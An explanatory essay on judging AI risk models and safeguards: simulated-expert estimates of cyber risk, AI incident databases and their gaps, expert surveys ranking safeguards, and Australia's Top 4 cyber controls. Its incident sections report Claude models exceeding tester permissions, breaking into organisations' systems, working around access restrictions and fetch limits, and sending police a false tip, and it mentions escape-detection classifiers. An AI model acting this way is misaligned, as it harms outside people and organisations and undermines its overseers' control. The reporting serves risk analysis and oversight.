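The human experts' estimates had flaws too. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate a third its size, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. But if the simulated experts also underestimate quantities in the other eight scenarios, then the share of risk assigned to each factor is wrong, as well as the totals. In the example above, suppose a human panel thought AI would multiply attempts per attacker by 5 instead of by 1.5, which is 70 percent lower. The share due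 to attempts would rise from 24 to 56 percent, making it the largest factor. The finding that attempts were never the main driver could therefore be partly a result of using simulated experts.

Better tests of simulated experts give mixed results. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated SaferAI's ransomware exercise with two other models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also worked on SaferAI's cyber report. Both models' estimates were again close to the human experts' on probabilities and further away on the numbers of attackers and attempts. Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases than the humans did when the attackers' AI was very capable. The low estimates that SaferAI found may therefore be specific to the model it used rather than typical of simulated experts.

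One disagreement, over the size of the ransom, arose because most of the simulated experts misread the question. The briefing said that 30 percent of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay hand over $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, the average across all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified that they wanted the amount a paying victim hands over, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median at every level. A human panel could misread a question in the same way, but asking it again would take weeks.

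Giving one model several personas doesn't create much independent opinion. Before any discussion, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw a summary of each other's views, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. SaferAI's five personas all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they probably amount to closer to one opinion than five.

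Lorenz and Fritz also asked simulated experts to predict how well various AI agents had done on hacking benchmarks, where the right answers are known. The two models' predictions correlated strongly with the actual results, at 0.91 to 0.98. This is good evidence that a language model can reason about AI's abilities, but much weaker evidence that it can estimate how many criminals will use those abilities or how much damage they'll do. The ranges the simulated experts considered plausible were also too narrow, containing the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

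### What the models leave out

SaferAI's models handle rare, very costly attacks poorly. Every estimate has an upper limit, because the researchers fitted bounded curves to the experts' answers. If the curve for damage runs from $200,000 to $2 million and peaks at $500,000, the formula above gives an average of $700,000, and the model assumes that no attack costs more than $2 million. If one attack in 1,000 actually costs $1 billion, those attacks alone add $1 million to the average. An expert could allow for this by raising every number, but Murray and colleagues think people find this hard to do intuitively. They recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

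The models also include only some of the connections between factors. Each stage's probability depends on success at the stage before, and each round of the simulation uses one expert's answers throughout, so an expert who expects AI to be very useful can raise several factors at once. But the models leave out the likely effect of a higher success rate on how many people attempt attacks, which affects the estimated benefit of safeguards. If halving the success rate also discourages a fifth of the attackers, the expected loss falls by 60 percent instead of 50. If the discouraged attackers switch to another kind of crime, some of that benefit disappears.

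The researchers assumed that defenders don't respond to AI, reasoning that attackers will probably adopt it faster. They also assumed that attackers can use all of the AI's abilities, either by jailbreaking a closed model or by using an open-weight one. The risk models therefore estimate the risk that AI companies' safeguards are supposed to reduce, but not how much the safeguards reduce it.

Murray and colleagues suggest adding another factor, the probability that attackers get unrestricted access. If attackers in the earlier example had a 40 percent chance of getting it and otherwise gained nothing from AI, the expected loss would be 0.4 × 5.4 + 0.6 × 1, or about 2.8 times the baseline. The safeguards would then have removed 60 percent of the added risk. An estimate of this probability would be more useful than a block rate because it would account for attackers who retry or switch to another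 model.

### Whether such models can be trusted

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop of 22 experts to describe the field's unsolved problems. Several of them, including Murray, work at SaferAI, so some of these criticisms come from the people who built the models.

They point out that a set of models covering only some scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk, which is useful for comparing safeguards but much less useful for showing that an AI system is safe. SaferAI's nine models may not give even a lower bound. Leaving out scenarios and extreme losses makes their total too low, but assuming passive defenders and unlimited access to AI makes it too high, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

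They also think the common assumption that a model's inputs are independent is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Modelling every such connection quickly becomes impractical, since a model with five inputs has ten pairs to consider and one with ten inputs has 45. A more detailed model can therefore be less reliable if experts have to guess most of the details. Another approach by Jackson and other colleagues includes defensive measures from the start, but it needs even more expert estimates.

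A simulated expert is itself an AI, so it may share the blind spots of the systems whose danger it estimates, and a sufficiently capable one might even give misleading answers. Because human experts are scarce, Jackson and colleagues don't want to rule out simulated ones, but they call for much more testing.

The most serious gap is that nobody has checked these models against real outcomes. As with the pandemic forecast, there are no AI catastrophes to compare them with, and even ordinary cyberattacks are hard to count because many victims don't report them. Researchers can still test parts of a model, for example by measuring how much AI helps novice hackers in a controlled trial. SaferAI has also made at least one testable prediction, that each ransomware group will carry out noticeably more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench. That model will need revising if the increase doesn't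 happen, but even if it does, it will be hard to tell how much of it is due to AI.

Jackson and colleagues argue more hopefully that models with different estimates of a risk can still rank safeguards in the same order. The yearly loss from a type of attack might be $100 million in one model and $1 billion in another. If safeguard A prevents more of that loss than B, and B more than C, in both models, a defender can choose A without knowing which total is right. The shared ranking would be more convincing if the models came from separate teams using different assumptions, because models built on the same assumption can all be wrong in the same way.

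SaferAI's models can't yet produce such a ranking because they don't include safeguards. Even a reliable ranking would only partly support the claim that a few safeguards remove most of the risk. The same three safeguards could rank highest in two models but together prevent 80 percent of the harm in one and 30 percent in the other.

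## What AI incident databases can and cannot show

Nobody has compared SaferAI's estimates with real losses. A handful of public incident databases come closest to listing real AI harms. They collect news stories, court filings and official notices about cases where AI hurt someone or nearly did. A few categories contain most of the incidents, much as a few kinds of defect made up most of Juran's list. But these databases miss much of the harm, and the incidents in them differ enormously in size.

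### Who records what

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a report, often a news article, and an editor decides whether it describes an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A crash involving a self-driving car counts, but a paper showing that a model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack doesn't. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

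The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a more automated service, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). It uses software to group news reports about the same event, summarise them and label the event an incident or a hazard. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it led to actual harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

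MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* doesn't gather its own cases. It uses a language model to classify the AIID's incidents by type of risk and by cause, and to rate the severity of several types of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count. It pools three collections, the AIID, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC, and counts 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, after removing duplicates and news reports that described no actual harm. About two thirds came from the OECD monitor alone.

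### The largest categories

A June 2026 copy of the MIT data contained 1,498 incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) lists the number in each of seven categories, and the shares below are calculated from those counts.

| Type of risk | Incidents | Share | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% | 38% |
| System failures and limitations | 314 | 21% | 59% |
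| Discrimination and toxic content | 243 | 16% | 75% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% | 88% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% | 96% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% | 98% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 24 | 2% | 100% |

Three of the seven categories hold three quarters of the incidents, but any three would hold 43 percent if incidents were spread evenly. The categories are also much broader than individual pathways to harm. "Malicious actors" covers scams, cyberattacks, weapons, disinformation and surveillance, and no single safeguard would stop all of those.

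The data on causes are more useful for choosing safeguards. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that people caused on purpose. Tools that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. Nearly all incidents happened after the AI system was released. These findings are good reasons to protect people from cloned voices and fake videos, if the aim is to reduce the most commonly reported harms.

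Even the ranking by count depends on which incidents the data include. Malicious use makes up 43 percent of Allmendinger and colleagues' pooled incidents, and system failures 13 percent. In a subset of 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), malicious use falls to 8 percent and system failures rise to 30 percent. One reason is that for 45 percent of the malicious incidents, nobody had identified the organisation that provided or deployed the AI. A regulator working from that subset would choose different priorities from one working from the whole pool.

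### Ranking by severity

A count of incidents leaves out how severe each one was, as the first three records in the MIT data show. The first, from 2015, concerns harm to children and has a severity rating of 3 for malicious content. The second, from 2018, concerns warehouse workers and has a 2 for physical harm. The third, also from 2018, concerns the passengers and crew of an aeroplane and has a 4 for physical harm. The last two are both system failures, so they add equally to that category's count even though the aeroplane incident is rated more severe.

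The ratings only put harms in order, so they can't be used to work out how much of the harm in the three records came from the aeroplane case. Its share would be 90 percent if each step up the scale meant ten times as much harm, but 44 percent if the steps were equal.

The same problem affects the whole database. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1 and only ten are rated 5. If each step up the scale adds the same amount of harm, those ten incidents account for 2 to 4 percent of the total, depending on how the others are rated. If each step multiplies the harm by ten, they account for 24 to 99 percent. A safeguard against the ten worst incidents could therefore remove very little of the financial harm or most of it, depending on the scale.

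Giudici and colleagues don't break severity down by the seven risk categories, so their figures can't show which category did the most harm. System failures, which rank second by number of incidents, would overtake malicious actors in total harm if the average failure did about 1.8 times as much harm as the average malicious incident (567 ÷ 314). Under the tenfold scale, a few more cases like the aeroplane could make that difference.

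They do rank ten types of harm by two measures, but the two rankings are almost exact opposites. The first measure is higher when more incidents have ratings near the top of the scale. The second combines direct, indirect and inferred harm, and measures how unevenly the incidents are spread across the five ratings.

| Type of harm | Rank by direct severity | Rank by unevenness |
| --- | --- | --- |
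| Malicious content | 1 | 10 |
| Civil rights | 2 | 9 |
| Privacy | 3 | 8 |
| Financial | 4 | 6 |
| Differential treatment | 5 | 7 |
| Democracy | 6 | 5 |
| Physical | 7 | 4 |
| Property | 8 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 9 | 2 |
| Environmental | 10 | 1 |

Giudici and colleagues suggest that the types of harm at the top of the second ranking may deserve closer attention when people set priorities, but their results give little support for this. A type of harm scores about 0.462 on the second measure if every incident has the same direct, indirect and inferred rating for it, whether that rating is negligible or catastrophic. Environmental harm scores 0.461 because almost every incident has the lowest rating for it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that only one incident in the tracker has a direct environmental rating above negligible. Giudici and colleagues also warn that a high score doesn't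 mean greater severity.

The first measure also has a weakness. It ranks physical harm seventh because most AI incidents don't injure anyone, but the few that do may include the worst cases in the database.

### How reliable the ratings are

People often disagree about how serious an incident was. In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each step on a severity scale means ten times as much harm, raters who are one step apart differ tenfold in their estimates.

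The study then compared eight language models' ratings with those the experts settled on after discussion. Several models agreed with the experts' ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, though this is a low standard for severity. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level on all five classification tasks only after the researchers improved the instructions for one task. They tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents.

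Coders seem to do better at identifying what kind of harm occurred. Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to label the type of risk, who suffered the harm and which organisations were involved. Its agreement with a human coder on 100 incidents was 0.92. They didn't rate severity. But agreement can be low even on questions that seem concrete. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people deciding which incidents matched a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles had an average agreement of only 0.56.

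Better classification of incidents can't supply facts that the sources lack. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes some uncertainty about cause, severity and the extent of harm as unavoidable.

### Why the counts can mislead

An incident usually enters a database because a journalist wrote about it. Atherton and McGregor expect databases to overrepresent wealthy countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and stories in English, and to underrepresent harms inside private organisations. Five companies account for 76 percent of the incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' SEC sample. The companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7 percent) in their filings.

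The main dangers of AI look very different in records that don't depend on the press. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) combines 6,297 incidents from software security advisories with 342 from AIAAIC. The advisories mostly describe technical problems such as data leaks, while AIAAIC's news summaries describe discrimination and the misuse of deepfakes.

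The databases also don't record how often people use AI without incident. If reported scams double while the use of AI triples, the risk per use has fallen by a third. In the MIT tracker, the share of incidents caused by systems that weren't capable or robust enough is falling, but the number of such incidents could still be rising. For example, an increase from 40 out of 100 incidents to 60 out of 300 would halve their share.

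Unlike an incident database, a controlled test records the total number of runs, so researchers can calculate how often incidents occur. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond what the testers had allowed, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs (21 percent). Researchers can compare that rate with the rate for another model or for the same model with a new safeguard. The rate applies to tests with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off, so it isn't an estimate of how often Claude misbehaves in ordinary use.

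AIID editors attach later articles and lawsuits about an event to the original incident, but they sometimes create one record for a whole campaign of events and another for a notable event within it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has settled whether a failure that recurs, or that harms many people separately, is one incident or many.

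OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, a single database entry from September 2026, summarises how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations between April and July. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case from January. These events could be counted as one, three or four incidents.

It can also be hard to establish whether AI was involved. A video that looks fake may be real, and automated detectors are unreliable. AIID editors therefore check whether a source says that material was AI-generated or only that somebody suspected it. If later reporting undermines the claim, they may reclassify or remove the incident.

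The AIID also contains many failures of safeguards but few of their successes, which is a more basic problem for evaluating them. It accepts a near miss if something outside the AI system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot. The editors usually leave out cases where a built-in safeguard worked, such as a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down. A filter that stopped 99 of 100 scams would therefore leave one record, the same as a filter that missed the only scam it faced. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely used system for doing so.

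None of the databases contains a catastrophe on the scale that AI companies' frameworks address, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The MIT tracker gives ten incidents its highest rating, "catastrophic", for direct financial loss, but the threshold for that rating is much lower. A short record can easily miss the largest events, so their absence is weak evidence that the risk is small. Without such a case, the databases also can't show which pathways would lead to a catastrophe. They can help people choose priorities among frequent harms, and a single well-documented case can disprove a claim that some safeguard never fails.

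### A review that led to one main fix

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, is a different kind of record, drawn from the company's own logs. It describes four types of behaviour on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

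In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This looks like good evidence for relying on a short list of safeguards, since one measure addresses nearly everything in the review.

The suspension should stop these actions in internal evaluations while it lasts and works as intended. It doesn't change Claude's tendency to work around restrictions, which could reappear wherever Claude has web access. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that some cases arose in internal use, which the suspension doesn't cover. Customers also need Claude to use the web. Suppose 60 of every 100 such actions happen in internal evaluations, 10 in employees' work and 30 in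 customers' work. The suspension would prevent 60 percent of the actions, but only 38 percent of the harm if each action in a customer's work did three times as much harm as one elsewhere.

The best-known case doesn't fit the common pattern. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, among other things, but hadn't forbidden submitting forms, so Claude had no such ban to get around. Clearer instructions might have prevented this case without preventing the others. The police system marked the tip as spam, so the case might count as a near miss under the AIID's rules.

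Cutting off the internet can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the four earlier break-ins, in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, so fixing that partner's tests would have prevented them. But Anthropic learned this only afterwards, and the cases it reported in October arose in other ways.

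The number of cases such a review finds depends on how thoroughly the company searches. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. It found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe. The wider search makes it much less likely that Anthropic missed another break-in as serious, though Claude may have missed some in its review.

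The suspension isn't Anthropic's only safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If incidents now become rarer, it will be hard to tell how much of the drop is due to the suspension.

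Repeating the UK test with a new safeguard would be more informative than another count of incidents. If the model took unauthorised action in none of 43 runs with the safeguard, compared with nine runs without it, that would be good evidence of an improvement in that setting. The true rate of unauthorised action with the safeguard could still be as high as about 7 percent.

### What reporting laws may add

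Companies know about failures that never reach the press, and new laws will require them to report some of these. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, within ten days if someone dies, and within 15 days in most other cases. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted California's definition, replacing an earlier one that tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

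These reports should make the databases less dependent on journalists, but they will leave out most near misses. The EU definition requires actual harm. California's covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to draw it out. Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report most of the cases in its October review under either law, because they did so little harm.

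A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents. Harm spread thinly across society is especially hard for a company to detect.

The wording of a reporting duty also affects which harms get attention. American companies must disclose risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies' filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. A regulator who relied on those filings would see risks heavily concentrated in certain types, partly because of the disclosure rules.

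Reports would be more useful for judging safeguards if companies also had to say how much people used each system, which safeguards were active, and how many similar attempts those safeguards had stopped. Researchers could then calculate rates and compare systems with and without a given safeguard. Outsiders would also need access to the reports, but the EU's serious-incident reports go to regulators, not the public. Publication may also reduce harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

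## What experts say when asked to rank AI safeguards

Incident records rarely show which safeguards were active, so researchers have also asked experts which ones they think would work. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large survey to do this for specific AI risks. The researchers asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers of the largest AI models could take. Three of the paper's six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation.

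The experts rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks listed in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harmful bias. They could also answer "I don't know" or "Not feasible". They then picked the combination of ten measures that they thought would reduce risk most. The researchers told them to assume throughout that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well, and a competent regulator oversaw it.

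Uuk and colleagues recommended eight measures as priorities. For each one, the table gives the lowest and highest share of experts who agreed it would work, depending on the risk.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70% | 86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% |
| Outside review of how a company tests its models | 63% | 83% |
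| Independent audits before release | 62% | 87% |
| Risk committees, internal auditors and similar oversight | 59% | 79% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51% | 78% |
| Filters on what goes into and comes out of a model | 51% | 84% |

These ratings are close together. With 76 respondents, a figure of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about 9 points even if the sample were random, so the order of the top few measures means little. Support was also broad: for disruption of critical sectors, most of the 27 measures each had the backing of more than half of the experts.

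The lists of ten separate the measures only a little better. If everyone had chosen at random, each measure would have appeared on about 37 percent of the lists (10 ÷ 27). All eight priority measures appeared on more than 40 percent, a threshold only slightly above chance. Independent audits were clearly above chance, appearing on almost two thirds of the lists.

How well a measure scored often depended on the risk. Agreement on filters varied by 33 points between risks, while agreement on whistleblower protections varied by only 9. The experts' comments explain some of the differences. Several thought emergency drills would help with sudden crises but not with slow harms such as bias, and some doubted that audits would catch bias or slowly developing risks. The percentages for each risk include all 76 experts' answers, but only 12 specialised in weapons risks and 8 in critical infrastructure,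 so most of the ratings for those risks came from experts in other areas.

A survey like this can quickly compare measures that no single experiment could, such as a content filter and a whistleblower policy. Uuk and colleagues ran theirs in August 2024 and published it that November. SaferAI's method, by contrast, needed about 50 estimates from each expert to model a single kind of cyberattack.

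### Agreement and effect

The survey recorded how many experts think a measure would work, but not how much harm they think it would prevent, so even 91 percent agreement is compatible with a very small effect. Suppose every expert believes measure A would cut a risk by 2 percent, while half believe measure B would cut it by 80 percent and half believe B would do nothing. A gets 100 percent agreement and B gets 50 percent, although on average the experts expect B to remove 20 times as much risk.

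Many of the top measures also work by producing information. An audit, an incident report or a whistleblower's complaint prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. The experts could assume that a competent regulator would, but in the cases the Belfer Center reviewed, outsiders usually couldn't confirm that the company had acted. Several participants complained that the study's assumptions may have made some measures look more effective than they would be in practice, and Uuk and colleagues accept this.

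Three of the eight priorities are checks on a model or its tests before release, so they would probably catch many of the same problems. Suppose audits alone would prevent 50 points of harm out of 100, and outside reviews of testing would prevent 45, of which 40 are the same. Filters would prevent only 25, all of which audits would miss. The two highest-rated measures, audits and reviews, would then prevent 55 points, while audits and filters would prevent 75. Asking experts for combinations of ten measures was a sensible way to account for this overlap, but Uuk and colleagues warn that the differences between the two rankings may just reflect inconsistent answers.

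(The paper also gives identical descriptions for two of the 27 measures, sharing safety cases and transparent governance structures. This is probably a copying mistake, but if the participants saw it, they rated one measure twice.)

The experts who answered may differ from those who didn't. The researchers invited 303 experts, and a quarter completed the survey. Another 29 started it but didn't finish. People from industry made up 17 percent of those invited but only 8 percent of those who finished, or six people, so the survey has little input from the people who would have to carry out the measures. The finding that at least 91 percent considered every measure feasible is therefore less reassuring.

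Experts can also rank only the safeguards they are given. This list covered actions by AI developers, so it left out DNA screening, which made up half of the safeguards in the pandemic forecast. It also left out a general slowdown in AI development, although the third-party limits could halt a particular model. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a later survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

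### Later surveys

Small panels can make a ranking unstable. In the *Expert Survey* (2025) of research priorities for AI reliability and security, experts scored research areas from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, and the researchers multiplied the two averages. Oversight of AI agents scored 19.70 out of 25 from nine raters, and tests of hacking ability scored 19.13 from four. If one of those four had rated importance a point higher, tests of hacking ability would have scored 20.19 and ranked above oversight.

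The MIT AI Risk Initiative's much larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked about risks instead of safeguards. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated the chance that, by 2030, each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe, meaning more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. They gave one estimate for each risk assuming no new measures against AI risks, and another assuming that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

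| Risk | No new measures | With pragmatic efforts | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive racing between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

For three of these four risks, the experts expected a broad programme of cost-effective measures to remove less than half of the chance of catastrophe. This is some evidence against the idea that a short list of safeguards would remove most of it. The experts' estimates are also well below the 68 percent cut in total pandemic risk that forecasters expected from two specific packages. The difference could come from the question, which described the pragmatic efforts in a single sentence. Each expert may have imagined a different programme, and some may have expected governments to do very little.

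The answers also suggest that the danger is spread across many risks. Even with pragmatic efforts, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The five highest chances add up to 58 percentage points and the other 19 to at least 95, so the top five make up at most 38 percent of the sum. The sum isn't the chance of a catastrophe, because one event could count under several risks. When each expert named three top concerns, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 percent of the lists.

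A few safeguards could still address many of these risks at once. The researchers note that one AI model can help with hacking, disinformation and weapons, so a measure applied to the model could reduce all three. They think such a measure would do much less to reduce inequality or the concentration of power, which arise from markets and politics.

The study can't identify which safeguards those would be. The researchers say they did not ask which measures would work or how hard each risk would be to reduce, and they suggest a separate Delphi study on those questions. The probabilities may also be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

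### Counting proposals

Counting the measures experts propose is another way to find out what they favour. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and researchers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* describes 23 categories for these measures under four headings: governance, technical security, operations and transparency.

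Testing and auditing is the largest category, with 127 entries, followed by risk management, with 125. These counts don't measure how much each safeguard matters, because they depend heavily on how finely each document divides its advice. Two documents, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 entries, or 45 percent. The documents also borrow from one another. The survey by Uuk and colleagues, one of the 13 documents, took many of its measures from at least two of the others, so a measure can appear several times even if several groups didn't independently decide that it works.

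A category can also be large because it is vague. The entries under risk management range from a formal method of hazard analysis to new checks when buying AI software. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 26 percent of experts answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, apparently because many didn't know what it was.

Some measures that experts value highly hardly appear among the 831 entries. Whistleblower protections, one of the eight priorities in the 2024 survey, account for ten, and aligning models with human values accounts for nine. In an earlier web version, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the MIT AI Risk Initiative called the scarcity of alignment measures striking because it considers alignment fundamental to preventing catastrophes. The researchers caution that frequency needn't reflect importance, and they didn't evaluate effectiveness, cost or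 how measures interact. The Initiative also instructs AI assistants that use its data to keep mitigation actions separate from evidence that those actions work.

The proposals also don't fully match what organisations do when something goes wrong. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used the categories built from the 831 entries to classify responses to real incidents, but had to add four main categories and nine subcategories.

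Companies' public statements are a similarly poor guide to which risks matter. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15 percent that of misalignment. Almost no company in the sample mentioned dangerous capabilities, competitive racing or the concentration of power, three of the five risks that the Delphi experts judged most severe. Companies may choose which risks to mention for legal or commercial reasons, and they may privately manage risks they don't mention.

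### The next unit of effort

In 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, published *What would actually reduce AI risk*, which ranks eleven priorities for people deciding where to work or donate. They include faster research on aligning and controlling AI, independent testing, emergency plans with an off-switch, better security at AI companies, preparations for an international slowdown, and pandemic defences such as wastewater monitoring and air filtration. Some items, such as training more people and improving the list, are not themselves safeguards.

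Todd first looked for actions that help, or at least do little harm, on many views of AI, then chose those most neglected relative to how much good they could do. This is a sensible way to choose where to put extra effort when people disagree about the dangers. A plan that depends on one contested theory may be useless or harmful if that theory is wrong, and a neglected field often has valuable work that nobody has started.

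Extra effort may do more good when spent on a safeguard that removes less risk overall. Suppose safeguard A receives $1 billion a year and removes 40 percent of a risk, and another $10 million would remove 0.1 percentage points more. Safeguard B receives $5 million and removes 1 percent, and another $10 million would remove 2 percentage points more. The next $10 million would remove 20 times as much risk if it went to B, even though B would then remove only 3 percent of the risk in total, compared with A's 40 percent.

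Todd's list therefore can't show that its eleven measures, or any few of them, would remove most AI risk, and Todd doesn't say they would. Todd writes that no single solution guarantees success, but that together the measures could greatly improve humanity's chances. The essay doesn't estimate how much risk each measure removes, and a reader choosing a career may not need that estimate.

The rule can also leave out safeguards that already do a lot. The filters that AI companies run on their models are not among the eleven priorities, but this is not evidence that they fail, since companies already pay for them. If governments fully funded wastewater monitoring, it would also drop off the list, just as it began to prevent the most harm.

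## The claim that four security controls stop 85 percent of intrusions

Unlike Todd, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which advises the Australian government on cyber security, gave a figure for how much a few measures could achieve against hacking. In 2010 it published guidance on stopping targeted intrusions that singled out four controls from a list of about 35: letting computers run only approved programs (application whitelisting), installing security fixes for applications, installing security fixes for operating systems, and limiting who has an administrator account, which can change settings and reach sensitive data.

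In *‘Top 4’ strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions*, ASD assessed that these four controls would mitigate "at least 85% of the intrusion techniques" its operations centre responded to. ASD chose them based on the threats it could observe, and called them the most effective controls available "at this point in time". The government then made them compulsory for its agencies.

Cyber security is a useful comparison for AI because organisations have used these controls for years, and researchers can check what happened to those organisations.

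### What the 85 percent counted

ASD's figure refers to techniques, and an intrusion usually involves several. An intruder might send a malicious attachment, run a program that steals passwords, and then log in as an administrator. The figure also covers only the cases that ASD's own centre handled. iTnews' *Overhaul of ASD's Top 4 cyber threat strategies* omitted that limit in 2017, reporting that the controls mitigate over 85 percent of techniques used in targeted intrusions. Shortening this further to 85 percent of intrusions, of attacks or of risk would change the claim in each case.

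Blocking 85 percent of techniques could stop far more or far fewer than 85 percent of intrusions. If an intruder needs three techniques in a row and the controls have an independent 85 percent chance of blocking each one, only about 0.3 percent of intrusions succeed (0.15³). But if the controls block 17 of 20 known techniques and the other three are enough to steal the files, an intruder who knows this will succeed every time. The share of harm prevented can also differ from the share of intrusions stopped, as it can with AI block rates, if the intrusions that get through do the most damage.

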